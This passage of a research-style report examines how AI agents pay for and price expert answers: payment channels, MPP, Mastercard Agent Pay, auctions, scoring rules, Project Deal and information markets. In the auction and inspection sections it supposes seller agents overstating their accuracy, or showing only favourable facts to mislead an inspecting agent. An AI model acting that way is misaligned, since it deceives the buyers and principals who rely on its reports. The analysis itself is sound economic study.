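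A *payment channel* does a similar job for one buyer and one seller. *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement* (Whiteside, Roscoe and colleagues, May 2026) announced channels for x402. The buyer locks a deposit in a program on the blockchain, then attaches a signed voucher to each request. Each voucher is for the total owed so far, so a buyer of three tariff codes at $0.40 each signs vouchers for $0.40, $0.80 and $1.20. The seller can check a voucher without consulting the blockchain and needs to cash only the latest one.

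x402's *Batch Settlement* gives the details that determine who can lose money. By default, the buyer's software deposits five times the maximum price of a request, which would be $2 for the tariff code. The unspent part goes back to the buyer when the channel closes. A buyer can also withdraw its deposit without the seller's help, but only after a delay, which is one day in the example settings. A seller that fails to cash its vouchers before then has worked for nothing. Since the example software cashes them every minute, this would take a long breakdown.

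Stripe and Tempo, a company with its own blockchain for stablecoin payments, launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026. MPP also starts with a 402 reply. The agent can then pay for a single request or open a *session*, which works much like an x402 channel. Tempo's *MPP Sessions* compares a session to a petrol pump that reserves an amount on a driver's card and charges the exact sum at the end. A basic session needs two blockchain transactions, one to open it and one to close it, however many vouchers the agent signs in between.

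x402 has not needed a blockchain transaction for every request since it added channels, although MPP's *Frequently asked questions* says it does and presents sessions as an advantage for that reason. One remaining difference is that MPP already handles cards and Bitcoin's Lightning network as well as stablecoins. Cards don't help with the tariff code, though, because Stripe's *MPP* lists a minimum of 50 cents for card payments, against one cent for stablecoins.

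Sessions suit goods that are delivered in pieces. MPP's *Sessions* gives the example of a language model priced at 0.0025 cents per *token* (a word or part of a word). The buyer signs a new voucher as each chunk of text arrives, so if the seller stops halfway, the buyer loses at most the price of one chunk. A tariff code is delivered all at once, so the importer still risks the full 40 cents.

Deposits also tie up money, because an MPP session does not close by itself when the agent has finished. The deposit stays locked until one side closes the session or the session expires. An agent that left $2 with each of 50 sellers would have $100 locked up. The principal's spending limit should therefore count deposits as well as purchases.

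| Method | Fee | Wait before delivery | When the seller's money is final | Getting money back | Who can lose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card, one sale at a time | $0.30 plus 2.9% | Card approval | After one to three business days, subject to disputes | Buyer can dispute the charge | Seller, if a dispute succeeds |
| x402, one payment at a time | $0.001 with Coinbase after the free allowance | Blockchain confirmation | Before delivery | Seller must send it back | Buyer, for one purchase |
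| Prepaid balance at Circle | A share of one network fee per batch | Signature check | When the batch settles | Buyer can withdraw what it has not spent | Buyer, for one purchase |
| x402 channel or MPP session | A few transactions for the whole series | Signature check | When the seller cashes its latest voucher | Unspent deposit returns to the buyer | Buyer, for the latest purchase; seller, for vouchers it cashes too late |
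| Monthly bill | One payment fee a month | None | When the buyer has paid the bill | Buyer can dispute the bill | Seller, for up to a month of work |

The share of sales that a channel saves depends on the price of the goods. At Coinbase's rate, settling 100 tariff codes one by one costs ten cents on sales of $40. A channel needs about four transactions (the deposit, the claim, the transfer to the seller and the refund), so it costs less than half a cent. The importer would hardly notice the difference. But 100 data lookups at a tenth of a cent each bring in only ten cents. Settling them one by one would cost that whole amount, while a channel would cost 4% of it.

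The time saved also matters more for some purchases than for others. A transaction on Tempo's blockchain becomes final in about half a second, which is a long time for a program that pays for every word it receives, but not for one that waits several seconds for an expert agent to classify a shipment.

### Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines

The card networks have responded by adopting much of this design. On 10 June, Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines, which is for payments as small as fractions of a cent. More than 30 companies, including Coinbase, Stripe and Tempo, joined as first participants and supporters.

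Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines* explains the service through the example of a coffee shop that wants a website. The shop's agent finds suppliers for images, text, a domain name and hosting, and presents a plan with an estimated budget. The owner approves a spending limit and chooses how to fund it, such as with a card, a stablecoin wallet or a line of credit. A program on a blockchain records the approval. The agent then pays the suppliers with vouchers, and the suppliers add up what they are owed and submit the total for settlement in their preferred currency.

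This resembles a payment channel, except that Mastercard guarantees the settlement, so a seller does not have to rely on an unknown buyer's deposit. A buyer that funds its limit with credit would not need to lock up money with each seller. Mastercard also issues credentials to agents and, through its network, to the parties on both sides. If those credentials can be traced to a registered company, the importer would have a better chance of finding the seller of a false code than with only a blockchain address.

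The guarantee mainly protects sellers, since it assures them of payment. Mastercard does not promise buyers their money back for a wrong answer. It also did not announce its fee, which matters more for a 40-cent sale than any other feature of the service.

Roberts reported in October 2026 that Mastercard's tool runs on x402, which Mastercard's product chief described as a messaging language that works with both cards and stablecoins. Armani (2026) reported in *Mastercard's $1.8B stablecoin bet, S&P 500 goes 24/7 on Hyperliquid* that Visa has contributed a card version of MPP and that Mastercard has agreed to buy BVNK, a stablecoin payments company, for up to $1.8 billion. Card and stablecoin companies are thus building on each other's systems, and a seller may soon not need to know which kind of money a buyer started with.

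### Dependence on USDC and a few companies

Anyone can build on x402 and MPP, but a few companies run the services that most traders would use. Circle issues USDC and operates two x402 facilitators. Coinbase created x402 and runs a facilitator that has processed more than 100 million transactions. It also runs the Bazaar, a directory where agents look for sellers. Coinbase's facilitator adds suitable sellers to the Bazaar after settling a payment for them.

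A fault at one of these companies could therefore stop many trades at once. The stablecoin can also lose value. In March 2023, USDC briefly traded below 90 cents after Circle disclosed that part of its reserves was in the failed Silicon Valley Bank. A similar fall would cost the importer about 20 cents on a $2 deposit. A seller with thousands of dollars in unspent earnings would lose far more, and might stop accepting USDC until the price recovered.

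Sellers can settle payments themselves or use another facilitator. With x402 channels, a seller that keeps its own signing key can change facilitator while its channels stay open. A seller that lets its facilitator sign has to cash its vouchers and refund its buyers before opening new channels elsewhere. Other stablecoins are also coming into use. Stripe supports a second dollar token, OUSD, which MPP's own session examples use.

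The same concentration makes control easier. Coinbase's facilitator declines payments that involve addresses that are under US sanctions or that Coinbase considers high-risk. A regulator that wanted to stop payments to a fraudulent seller could start with a handful of companies instead of thousands of agents. But the seller can move to a new address or find a less careful facilitator, and these companies could also shut out an honest seller by mistake.

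### Whether payment is still an obstacle

For an answer that costs 40 cents, the payment fee is no longer a serious obstacle. In the earlier example, buying the code was worthwhile once an error cost more than $2.81. If the seller passed on a card fee of 31 cents, that threshold would rise to $4.76. Coinbase's fee of a tenth of a cent would raise it by less than one cent. Current prices may make the new systems look somewhat cheaper than they are, because Coinbase gives away the first 1,000 settlements a month and Stripe can cover buyers' network fees on Tempo. But even a fee ten times Coinbase's would be only 2.5% of the 40-cent price.

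Getting money back is harder than with cards. Visa observes that the rules for disputing a card payment assume a human pace and one clear order, and that there is no settled way to undo a payment that has passed through a chain of agents. The importer can write off 40 cents, but the harm to the market is greater, because a seller that cheats thousands of buyers keeps all the money when no single buyer has lost enough to pursue it.

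Holding the money until the buyer has received an answer would protect buyers from sellers that deliver nothing. It would give them little protection against wrong answers, because customs may correct a tariff code months after the sale, and few sellers would wait that long for 40 cents.

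## How an answer is priced and a seller chosen

The importer's agent can pay 40 cents with almost no fee, but it still has to judge whether that price is reasonable. Very little of the price covers computing. Most of a seller's spending comes before its first sale, when it gathers customs rulings and trains and tests the model, and after that it must keep up with tariff changes. Suppose, for illustration, that all this costs $50,000 a year. At 40 cents a code, the seller needs about 125,000 sales a year to cover it. If competition pushed the price down to the cost of computing, the seller could not recover the $50,000 however many codes it sold.

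The same code is also worth very different amounts to different buyers. In the earlier example, the importer's agent was right 80% of the time and the expert 96%. By the buying rule, the expert's code is worth up to $7.95 to an importer that loses $50 from an error, but only 27 cents to one that loses $2. At a price of 40 cents, the second importer won't buy, although serving it would cost almost nothing, and the first pays about a twentieth of what it would have been willing to pay. The seller could earn more by charging each buyer according to what an error would cost that buyer. A buyer agent should therefore keep that figure private, which is difficult if its request has to include the value of the shipment.

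### What protects a seller's margin

If two sellers offer the same answer and have the same costs, each can take the other's customers by charging slightly less, so the price falls until it barely covers the computing. If their costs differ, the price falls only to the higher of the two costs, because the seller with that cost can't go lower without losing money and the other has no reason to. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) gives the example of two model providers, one that spends one cent to generate a token and charges six, and another that spends four cents and charges seven. If they competed for a user's task, the price would fall to four cents per token.

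Something similar has happened in the market for AI models. Anyone with suitable hardware can host an open model, whose trained weights are free to download, while only the developer and its partners can offer a closed one. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Open models there cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. The number of companies hosting models rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and some open models had more than 20 hosts. Developers mostly kept closed models at their launch price.

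In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens at six times the price of open ones. The OpenRouter usage study *State of AI* (2026) found that, across different models, a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But when Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same model, they estimated that a 10% price cut raised use by slightly more than 10%. Neither figure fully isolates the effect of price, but the contrast is consistent with buyers caring far more about price when the goods are identical.

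An expert agent can charge well above its computing cost as long as buyers can't get an equally good answer elsewhere, which favours sellers with private data.

### Posted and metered prices

With a posted price per call, such as TradePulse's 15 cents, the seller has to guess what buyers will pay. The buyer only has to compare prices, provided its agent does so instead of taking the first offer. But prices may reveal little about quality. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, bought access to six open models from competing hosts and tested the answers. Prices for the same model differed by a factor of up to 8.8. On multi-step mathematics, one Llama model scored from 40% to 75% depending on the host, since hosts compress models and run them in different ways.

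Expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price had almost no correlation with accuracy. In 5 of the 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host was more than five percentage points less accurate than the best one, as was the most expensive host in 3. Some of these comparisons used few questions, but if price is a poor guide to accuracy when every seller runs the same model, it is unlikely to be a better one when each expert runs its own.

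A single price can also attract an unrepresentative set of questions. In the earlier example, the expert was right on 98% of easy shipments and 90% of hard ones, or 96% overall. If buyers keep the easy shipments and send only the hard ones, a seller that truthfully advertises 96% will be right on 90% of the questions it receives.

A metered price rises with the amount of work, so a hard shipment can cost more than an easy one. Model providers charge separately for the text they receive, the text they write and the model's internal reasoning, and give a large discount on repeated text they have stored. Demirer and colleagues report that reasoning usually costs the most per token. A tariff code is only ten digits long, so the buyer would be paying mostly for reasoning, which it may never see. The buyer would have to trust the seller's token count, and a seller that charges by the token earns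 more if its model reasons for longer.

The bill is also hard to predict. For *MarketBench*, a test of whether AI agents know enough about themselves to take part in a market, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to forecast how many tokens they would need for software repairs. Gemini 3 Pro forecast about 1,800 per task and used about 56,000. A cap on the bill would protect the buyer from such an overrun, but a seller that reaches the cap may stop before finding the right answer.

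### Auctions on price

Sellers can instead submit sealed bids for each question. If the winner receives what it bid, every seller has to guess what the others will bid. A seller that could do the work for 10 cents may bid 39 because it expects the next-lowest bid to be 40.

A second-price auction makes this guessing unnecessary. The lowest bidder wins but is paid the second-lowest bid, so, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* explains, a seller's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it receives. Suppose a seller with a cost of 10 cents bids 20. If the lowest rival bid is 40, it receives 40 cents, just as it would have by bidding 10. If the lowest rival bid is 15, it loses a sale that would have earned it a profit of 5 cents. Any extra sales it won by bidding below 10 cents would be made at a loss.

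Price alone is not enough to choose a seller if some bidders are incompetent. Rontogiannis and colleagues designed a platform that grades every answer, excludes providers once there is enough evidence that their accuracy is below a chosen threshold, and runs a second-price auction among the rest. They simulated it with recorded answers from Llama and Qwen models, and estimated the providers' costs from list prices by assuming a 25% markup.

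What the buyer paid depended on how close the next qualified rival was in cost. On graduate-level science questions, the buyer paid 10% more than the winner's cost and 12% less than its list price. On school mathematics, the nearest rival was much more expensive, and the buyer paid 71% more than the winner's cost and 37% more than its list price. These figures exclude extra payments for trying out other providers. An auction can leave a buyer worse off than a posted price when one seller has a large advantage, which may be common in narrow fields of expertise.

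The platform also needs a great many answers that it can grade. The cheapest qualified provider became the most used only after about 10,000 mathematics questions and 30,000 science questions. An importer with a few hundred shipments would never reach those numbers, but a platform serving many importers might. Rontogiannis and colleagues add that collusion between bidders could defeat the design.

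### Auctions on price and accuracy

A minimum accuracy treats every seller above it as equally good. A scored auction instead counts each percentage point, by adding the expected cost of errors to the price:

total = price + (1 − accuracy) × cost of an error

Suppose three sellers bid for the tariff question.

| Seller | Stated accuracy | Price | Total if an error costs $2 | Total if an error costs $50 | Total if an error costs $200 |
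|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | $0.40 | $0.48 | $2.40 | $8.40 |
| B | 92% | $0.10 | $0.26 | $4.10 | $16.10 |
| C | 97% | $1.50 | $1.56 | $3.00 | $7.50 |

If an error costs $50, A has the lowest total and wins. Under the second-price rule it can receive up to $1.00, because at that price its total would equal C's $3.00. B is the best choice when an error costs less than $7.50, A when it costs between $7.50 and $110, and C when it costs more than $110.

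The importer's agent could also do the work itself for five cents, with 80% accuracy. If an error costs $50, the expected total cost is $10.05. If A were the only seller, it could therefore charge up to $7.95, after allowing for the ten-cent transaction cost. Competition from B and C saves the importer $6.95 on the code, even though neither makes the sale. If another seller used a new general model to match A's 96% accuracy for one cent, A could charge no more than one cent.

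This works only if the stated accuracies are true. Suppose B claims 98% instead of 92%. Its total then appears to be $1.10, so it wins and can be paid up to $1.40 under the second-price rule. B's errors still cost the importer $4.00 on average, so the real total can reach $5.40. If A had won and been paid the full $1.00, the total would have been $3.00. When an error costs $50, each extra percentage point of accuracy a seller claims is worth 50 cents to it, which is more than A's whole asking price.

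*Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) proposes a second-price auction for units of information in which sellers do best to state their costs truthfully. The auction has a similar limit because in many data markets only the seller knows how good the data is.

A seller can also misjudge its own accuracy without intending to deceive. In *MarketBench*, the models estimated their chance of completing each of 93 software tasks. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each completed 80.6% of the tasks, but Gemini's average estimate was 92.9% and GPT-5.2's was 63.2%. Fradkin and Krishnan calculated a bid from each estimate and compared it with a randomly drawn maximum price. Gemini won 84.6% of these simulated auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%.

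When the researchers showed each model a summary of its past results, its estimates generally improved, but average profits barely changed. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may estimate their limits more accurately.

*Agora* (2026) suggests correcting such estimates before using them. An auction based on models' reported confidence did worse than the baseline on four of five tests. When the reports were corrected for each model's usual over- or underconfidence, the auction beat the baseline on all five, by 0.2 to 8.7 percentage points. A buyer should likewise score sellers on measured accuracy, though for tariff codes this means waiting for customs or paying an expert to check a sample.

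### *Agent Exchange*

Yang and colleagues propose *Agent Exchange*, a platform that would run scored auctions automatically. They modelled it on online advertising exchanges, which auction space on a web page within a tenth of a second while the page loads. The platform would first turn a user's request into a structured task with an objective, a subject area, limits on time and money, and measurable quality requirements. It would then invite bids from "hubs", which organise teams of agents, and score the bids on price, quality, time and risk. A version of the second-price rule would set the payment.

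The winning hub would divide the work among its agents, through another auction if necessary. If too few hubs bid, the platform would assign the task directly at a standard price based on past sales. A narrow field may often have only one or two sellers, so direct assignment could become the norm. A new field would have no past sales to base the price on.

Yang and colleagues suggest dividing a team's payment by Shapley value, which is the average amount a member adds across every order in which the team could have come together. Suppose a classifier could earn 30 cents alone, a translator nothing, and the two together 40 cents. The classifier adds 30 cents if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so it receives 35 cents, and the translator receives the other five.

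The only test of the auction so far is a simulation of 1,350 trials. Yang and colleagues built ten agent profiles from the public descriptions and usage records of real software tools. The agents did no work, and a formula determined whether each task succeeded. The auction reached an average quality of 0.934, compared with 0.929 for choosing agents at random and 0.939 for choosing the cheapest capable agent. These differences are small compared with the variation between trials, about 0.06.

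The simulation also assumed that agents report their abilities honestly, have complete information and never change. It covered a single round, so no agent could learn to exploit the rules. Nobody has yet tested the design with false claims, strategic bids, real work that somebody must check, or real money.

### Payment by result

A buyer can avoid relying on stated accuracy by paying only for correct answers, but this helps little if the fee is small and an error is expensive. A would have to charge about 42 cents per correct code to recover its 40 cents per attempt, and B about 11 cents. B would still look cheapest, because it loses only its fee when it is wrong, while the importer loses $50.

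The seller therefore also needs to pay a penalty for each error. Fradkin and Krishnan give a formula for the lowest price that such a seller can accept:

lowest price = (cost of an attempt + penalty × chance of failure) ÷ chance of success

With a penalty of $50, A needs $2.50 per correct code, C $3.09 and B $4.46. This is the same ranking as in the scored auction, but no seller has to state its accuracy. If B mistakenly believed it was right 98% of the time, it would ask for $1.12 and win. Even if it were paid the second-lowest price of $2.50, it would lose about $1.80 per code on average, so B would pay for its overconfidence, not the importer.

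However, B has to be able to pay. A hundred wrong codes would cost it $5,000, and a seller that earns cents per answer could disappear. Both sides also need to learn the result, which depends on customs, and agree on it. An importer could blame the seller for an error caused by its own poor description of the goods. Payment by result suits work that a program can check immediately, such as a software repair with automated tests, much better than it suits tariff advice.

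### Paying for honest forecasts

The importer's agent might instead pay a separate forecaster to estimate the chance that A's code is correct. A *proper scoring rule* sets the forecaster's pay so that it expects to earn most by reporting what it really believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, which meteorologists developed for weather forecasts. Let *p* be the reported probability, and let *x* be 1 if the code turns out to be correct and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's penalty is

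(*p* − *x*)²

If the forecaster really believes that the probability is *q*, it expects a penalty of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster reports. The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero when the report matches the belief and positive otherwise, so a forecaster who reports honestly has the lowest expected penalty and the highest expected pay.

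Suppose the forecaster receives 10 cents minus 10 cents times the penalty, and believes that a code has a 92% chance of being correct. It expects to earn 9.26 cents if it reports 92%, and 9.23 cents if it reports 98%. Under the more obvious scheme of paying 10*p* cents if the code is correct and 10(1 − *p*) cents if it isn't, a forecaster that thinks a code more likely right than wrong expects to earn the most by reporting 100%.

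The example also shows how weak the incentive is. If B forecast its own accuracy and the scored auction used that forecast, claiming 98% would earn B $1.30 from the sale and cost it less than 0.05 cents in the score. To outweigh the gain, the stake would have to rise from 10 cents to about $361, which is far too much for a 40-cent code.

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM eBay*, prove a general version of this condition for a market in fine-tuned models, which buyers use as starting points for their own training. Sellers state the writing style of their models. The platform measures that style with hidden prompts and adjusts the payment for each sale using a quadratic score similar to Brier's. Honesty is a seller's best choice only if the seller would lose at least as much in score payments from a false claim as it would gain from extra sales.

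In the simulations, 40% of sellers tried to misstate their writing style. The average error in the claims was 0.364 in an auction without scoring, 0.147 when the platform checked claims but paid a fixed price, and 0.015 with scoring. In a separate experiment with real models, scoring reduced buyers' training by 8.5% compared with trusting the sellers' claims, with an uncertainty range of 1% to 16%. But the platform can measure writing style before the sale, whereas it could not check at that point whether a tariff code was correct.

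Scoring rules are therefore most useful when the forecaster does not also sell the answer, cannot influence the result, and will eventually have its forecast checked. The buyer doesn't have to check every forecast. If a specialist reviews a random one in a hundred forecasts and the buyer multiplies the stake on those by a hundred, the forecaster's expected pay stays the same.

A scoring rule rewards honest forecasts, but these can still be inaccurate if the forecaster doesn't know enough. Four of the six models in *MarketBench* would have had better Brier scores if they had given their overall success rate as the forecast for every task.

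### Bargaining and *Project Deal*

Two agents can also bargain directly, without rival bids or a platform. Each has a private price limit and a reason to hide it, so good trades can fail. If a code is worth 27 cents to the buyer and the seller would accept 20 but holds out for 40, they miss a trade that would have benefited both. *Evolution of Market Microstructure* cites a theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. It shows that when neither side can be sure that the buyer values the good more than the seller does, no bargaining procedure guarantees every worthwhile trade unless somebody subsidises it or forces both sides to take part.

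Bargaining also rewards the better negotiator, as Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) showed with real people and goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. For a week, the agents advertised items, made offers and closed deals in the company's chat system without anyone approving or correcting their actions.

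Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Participants did not know how the markets differed, or that they would exchange real goods according to the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

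For the same item across the markets, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more as a seller than a Haiku agent did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were substantial, since the average price was about $20 and the median $12. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku.

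The people with the weaker model did not notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. The survey also asked them to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

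The instructions people gave their agents mattered less than the model the agents ran on. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard received about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who gave the same instruction did not pay less.

An importer would be even less likely to notice if its agent regularly overpaid by a few cents, because it would not normally see what a better agent would have paid. Anyone checking later could find out only if the agent had recorded the competing offers as well as the one it accepted.

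The participants were volunteers employed by the company that made all the agents, and they traded with colleagues. The agents also had little information about the people they represented, and one bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Anthropic calls the project a pilot experiment and notes that the price gaps may be somewhat overstated if Opus agents were also better at finding promising deals.

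*Project Deal* is even weaker evidence about markets for expertise, because almost everything on sale was a second-hand object. A buyer can inspect a bicycle when collecting it, but can't see whether a tariff code is correct. The bicycle's owner can also sell it only once, whereas an expert agent can sell the same kind of answer thousands of times at almost no extra cost. The experiment therefore did not test whether agents can judge advice, or whether sellers could recover the cost of building their expertise.

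The sums were also much larger than a typical micro-transaction. Opus's advantage as a buyer was about an eighth of the average price, which would be five cents on a 40-cent code. If each message cost a third of a cent in computing, a strong negotiator could still profit from haggling over those five cents. But the other side would lose whatever the negotiator gained, and both would have paid for the messages, so a posted price would leave them better off in total.

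## Letting a buyer judge information before paying for it

Once a buyer has seen a tariff code, it no longer needs to buy it, which isn't true of a physical good such as a bicycle. If the seller shows the importer's agent the ten digits, the agent can copy them onto the declaration without paying the 40 cents. If the seller shows it nothing, the agent has to pay without any information about the answer.

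A buyer must see information to know its worth, but after seeing it, the buyer no longer needs to pay. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) described this as a fundamental paradox in the demand for information. Economists now call it the *inspection paradox*.

A partial preview doesn't help much, because even part of the code is valuable. TradePulse sells the first six digits for 15 cents, and the first four answer the hardest question about the filament, which is whether it belongs under 3916 or 3907. The seller could show its reasoning and hide the code, but if the reasoning cites the note on form and material, the buyer can work out the heading from it.

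### How hidden quality drives out good sellers

Arrow expected that a buyer who cannot inspect information might pay based on the average value of similar information in the past. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) used the example of used cars to show how paying an average price can drive good products out of a market. The owner of a good car won't accept the price of an average one and withdraws it from sale. The average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw theirs too.

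Suppose an error costs the importer $4. By the buying rule, a code from a careful seller that is right 96% of the time is worth up to 59 cents, and a code from a careless seller that is right 82% of the time is worth 3 cents. If half the sellers are careless and the importer's agent can't tell which, it will pay at most the average, 31 cents. If the careful sellers need 40 cents to cover their costs, they leave, and only the 3-cent codes remain. The importer loses a purchase that would have benefited both sides. Companies that sell expensive secrets use non-disclosure agreements to avoid this, but enforcing one in court wouldn't be worthwhile for a 40-cent code.

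### A copy that reads and forgets

The paradox depends on the buyer's inability to forget. *Reinforcement Learning from Information Bazaar Feedback*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, mentions a suggestion by John Wentworth that a person could decide on a purchase under a drug that blocks long-term memory. A language model needs no drug, because it can read a text without storing it permanently. For the tariff code, the procedure could run like this:

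1. The importer's agent starts a temporary copy of itself in a sealed computing environment and gives it the question and the budget.
2. The seller sends the code and its reasoning to the copy. The importer's agent cannot see them.
3. The copy judges whether the answer is worth 40 cents. It can send out only "buy" or "pass".
4. If the copy buys, the environment releases the money to the seller and the code to the importer's agent. If it passes, the environment erases the copy and everything it has read.

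### The Information Bazaar

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated market built on this principle, called the Information Bazaar. The goods were passages from 725 research papers about language models. Each passage belonged to the institutions of the paper's first and last authors, and its price depended on how often other papers cited the first author. A language model wrote each question to be answered by a particular passage, called the "gold" passage, and the researchers kept the best 110 questions.

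A buyer agent first posted a *tender* with its question and maximum budget. Seller agents searched their own passages and replied with *quotes*, each containing the full passage, a price and a relevance score. Software selected the three most relevant quotes, and a language model read them and decided which to buy. The market then erased the rejected passages from the buyer's memory. The buyer could ask follow-up questions based on what it had bought, and it wrote its final answer using only passages it had paid for.

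To measure the effect of inspection, the researchers offered each model the gold passage and two alternatives, showing it either the full text or only the paper and section titles. With the full text, GPT-4 bought the gold passage alone 17% more often, Llama 2 18% more often and GPT-3.5 about 5% more often. GPT-4 was also less likely to buy nothing, so inspection led it to buy good passages that it would have rejected based on their titles alone.

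In the full market, passages cost about $10 each in play money. A Llama 2 buyer gave better answers as its budget rose from $10 to $200. When it could see only titles, its answers stopped improving after it had spent about $50, and inspecting passages before buying helped most at higher spending. GPT-4 judged the answers, and on a sample of 50 it agreed with two human judges about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

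The models also made irrational purchases. When the researchers offered two rewordings of one passage at the same price, GPT-3.5 tended to buy both. It stopped when they had it simulate a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who wanted to save money. When one version cost more, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 made more mistakes. Llama 2 also favoured the last offer in the list and GPT-3.5 avoided the first, so a seller could have gained sales from its position.

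All three models are now several generations old, and newer ones may not make these mistakes. But newer models would not fix the experiment's design, in which sellers never changed their prices and none wrote a passage to deceive the buyer. Rahaman and colleagues also prove that inspection never leaves a buyer worse off, but the proof assumes that reading an item can't make it less attractive. Their experiment contradicts this assumption, because the models found the alternatives less attractive after reading. The assumption also excludes much of the point of inspection, which is to reject bad goods.

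Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models. *LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Simulating Strategic and Goal-Oriented Data Marketplaces* (2025) comes fairly close, but it measures how well simulated trade in datasets reproduces the patterns of real data markets, such as the number of purchases per buyer. In *Diagon*, buyers who had seen the finished work still had trouble judging work that was neither excellent nor useless. Inspection may therefore help the importer reject an obviously bad answer, but not determine whether a plausible code is correct.

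### When the inspector needs advice

A seller can also mislead an inspector by choosing what to show. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. One fact would raise the estimate to 40%, and a second would then lower it to 20%. A seller who knows both earns more by offering only the first, because the larger change looks more valuable. A seller of tariff advice could likewise show the note that supports its suggested code and omit the exclusion that rules that code out.

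Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting the inspecting copy buy advice itself. It would post the offer to the market and ask whether to accept it. Another seller might then supply the missing exclusion for two cents. Another copy would inspect that advice, and so on up to a fixed depth.

When a buyer pays for advice on which information to buy, it has to keep that advice afterwards. Suppose a person can eat rice, raw legumes or boiled legumes, and boiled legumes are the best choice. Sellers offer two facts, that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy, and an adviser adds that boiling removes the toxins. If the inspector uses the adviser's fact only to choose between the sellers' facts and then forgets it, the person never learns about boiling and settles for rice. The proposed protocol therefore passes all purchased advice on to the final decision.

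Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that an ideal reasoner, before seeing any offers, would expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other protocol that bases the final decision only on purchased information. The proof takes the offers as given, so it does not cover sellers that adapt their offers to the protocol. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server but report no experiments with it.

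They also acknowledge a weakness in a related scheme they designed for training AI models. An objection that is easy to make can defeat a correct claim if the rebuttal takes a lot of work. The same could happen in a market where codes sell for 40 cents each, because no seller would pay a customs lawyer for an hour's work to defend one answer.

### What forgetting does to a bargain

In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) use game theory to analyse forgetting. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories but leaves the person aware of having taken it. In one example, a spy wants to sell a list of names to a foreign agency. The agency pays an intermediary and reads the list, then either keeps the list or takes the pill and gets its money back. Without the pill, the agency could keep both the names and the money, so the spy would not show the list.

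The agency could also make the spy take the pill after a sale, so that nobody else can buy the names. An expert agent could hardly agree to that, because its business is selling the same kind of answer repeatedly.

Forgetting can also affect prices. Suppose a seller meets the same customer on two days and knows only that the good is worth between $0 and $1 to the customer, with every value equally likely. A seller that remembers the first day will charge 30 cents that day. On the second day, it will charge 60 cents if the customer bought on the first day and 30 cents if not. The customer foresees this, and so refuses on the first day if the good is worth less than 60 cents to them. The seller earns 45 cents on average. A seller that forgets the first day charges 50 cents both times and earns 50 cents on average.

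By the same figures, however, the customers' average benefit over the two days falls from 32.5 cents to 25 cents. A seller's promise to forget what the importer has paid before therefore does not necessarily benefit the importer. Schlegel and Sun's results are purely theoretical and assume that the players reason perfectly.

### Buying facts one at a time

*Paying to Know* (Ventirozos and Shardlow, 2026) proposes a market that needs no erasure because the buyer risks only a little money at each step. In its main example, an agent looking for a reliable used car for under £9,000 pays the seller £0.25 for a summary of the service history, then perhaps £1.50 for invoices and diagnostic codes. It pays other companies small fees to check for theft, unpaid finance and past write-offs. It puts down £20 towards an independent inspection only if the car passes these checks. An agent buying a drive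 belt that costs £15 to £35 would spend a few pence at most, for example to confirm that the belt fits the engine.

Ventirozos and Shardlow took no measurements, and they describe their claims about competition as hypotheses and their prices as illustrations. They also set aside the possibility that sellers will withhold unfavourable facts. A seller whose car has a poor service history can decline to sell that history, although a wary buyer might infer that it is poor.

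This method works better for a car than for a tariff code, because the facts about a car are worth much less than the car. If the expert sold the four-digit heading for 5 cents and the remaining digits for 35, the importer could get the answer to its main question for only 5 cents. To avoid this, the expert would have to charge most of the price for the heading, and the importer would again have to pay most of the price before judging the information.

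The seller also learns about the buyer from these purchases. Ventirozos and Shardlow see this as an advantage, because an agent that has spent £3 to £5 on facts about a car is clearly a serious buyer. But the seller can also conclude that this buyer will pay more, and can see the buyer's concerns from its questions.

### Who guarantees the erasure

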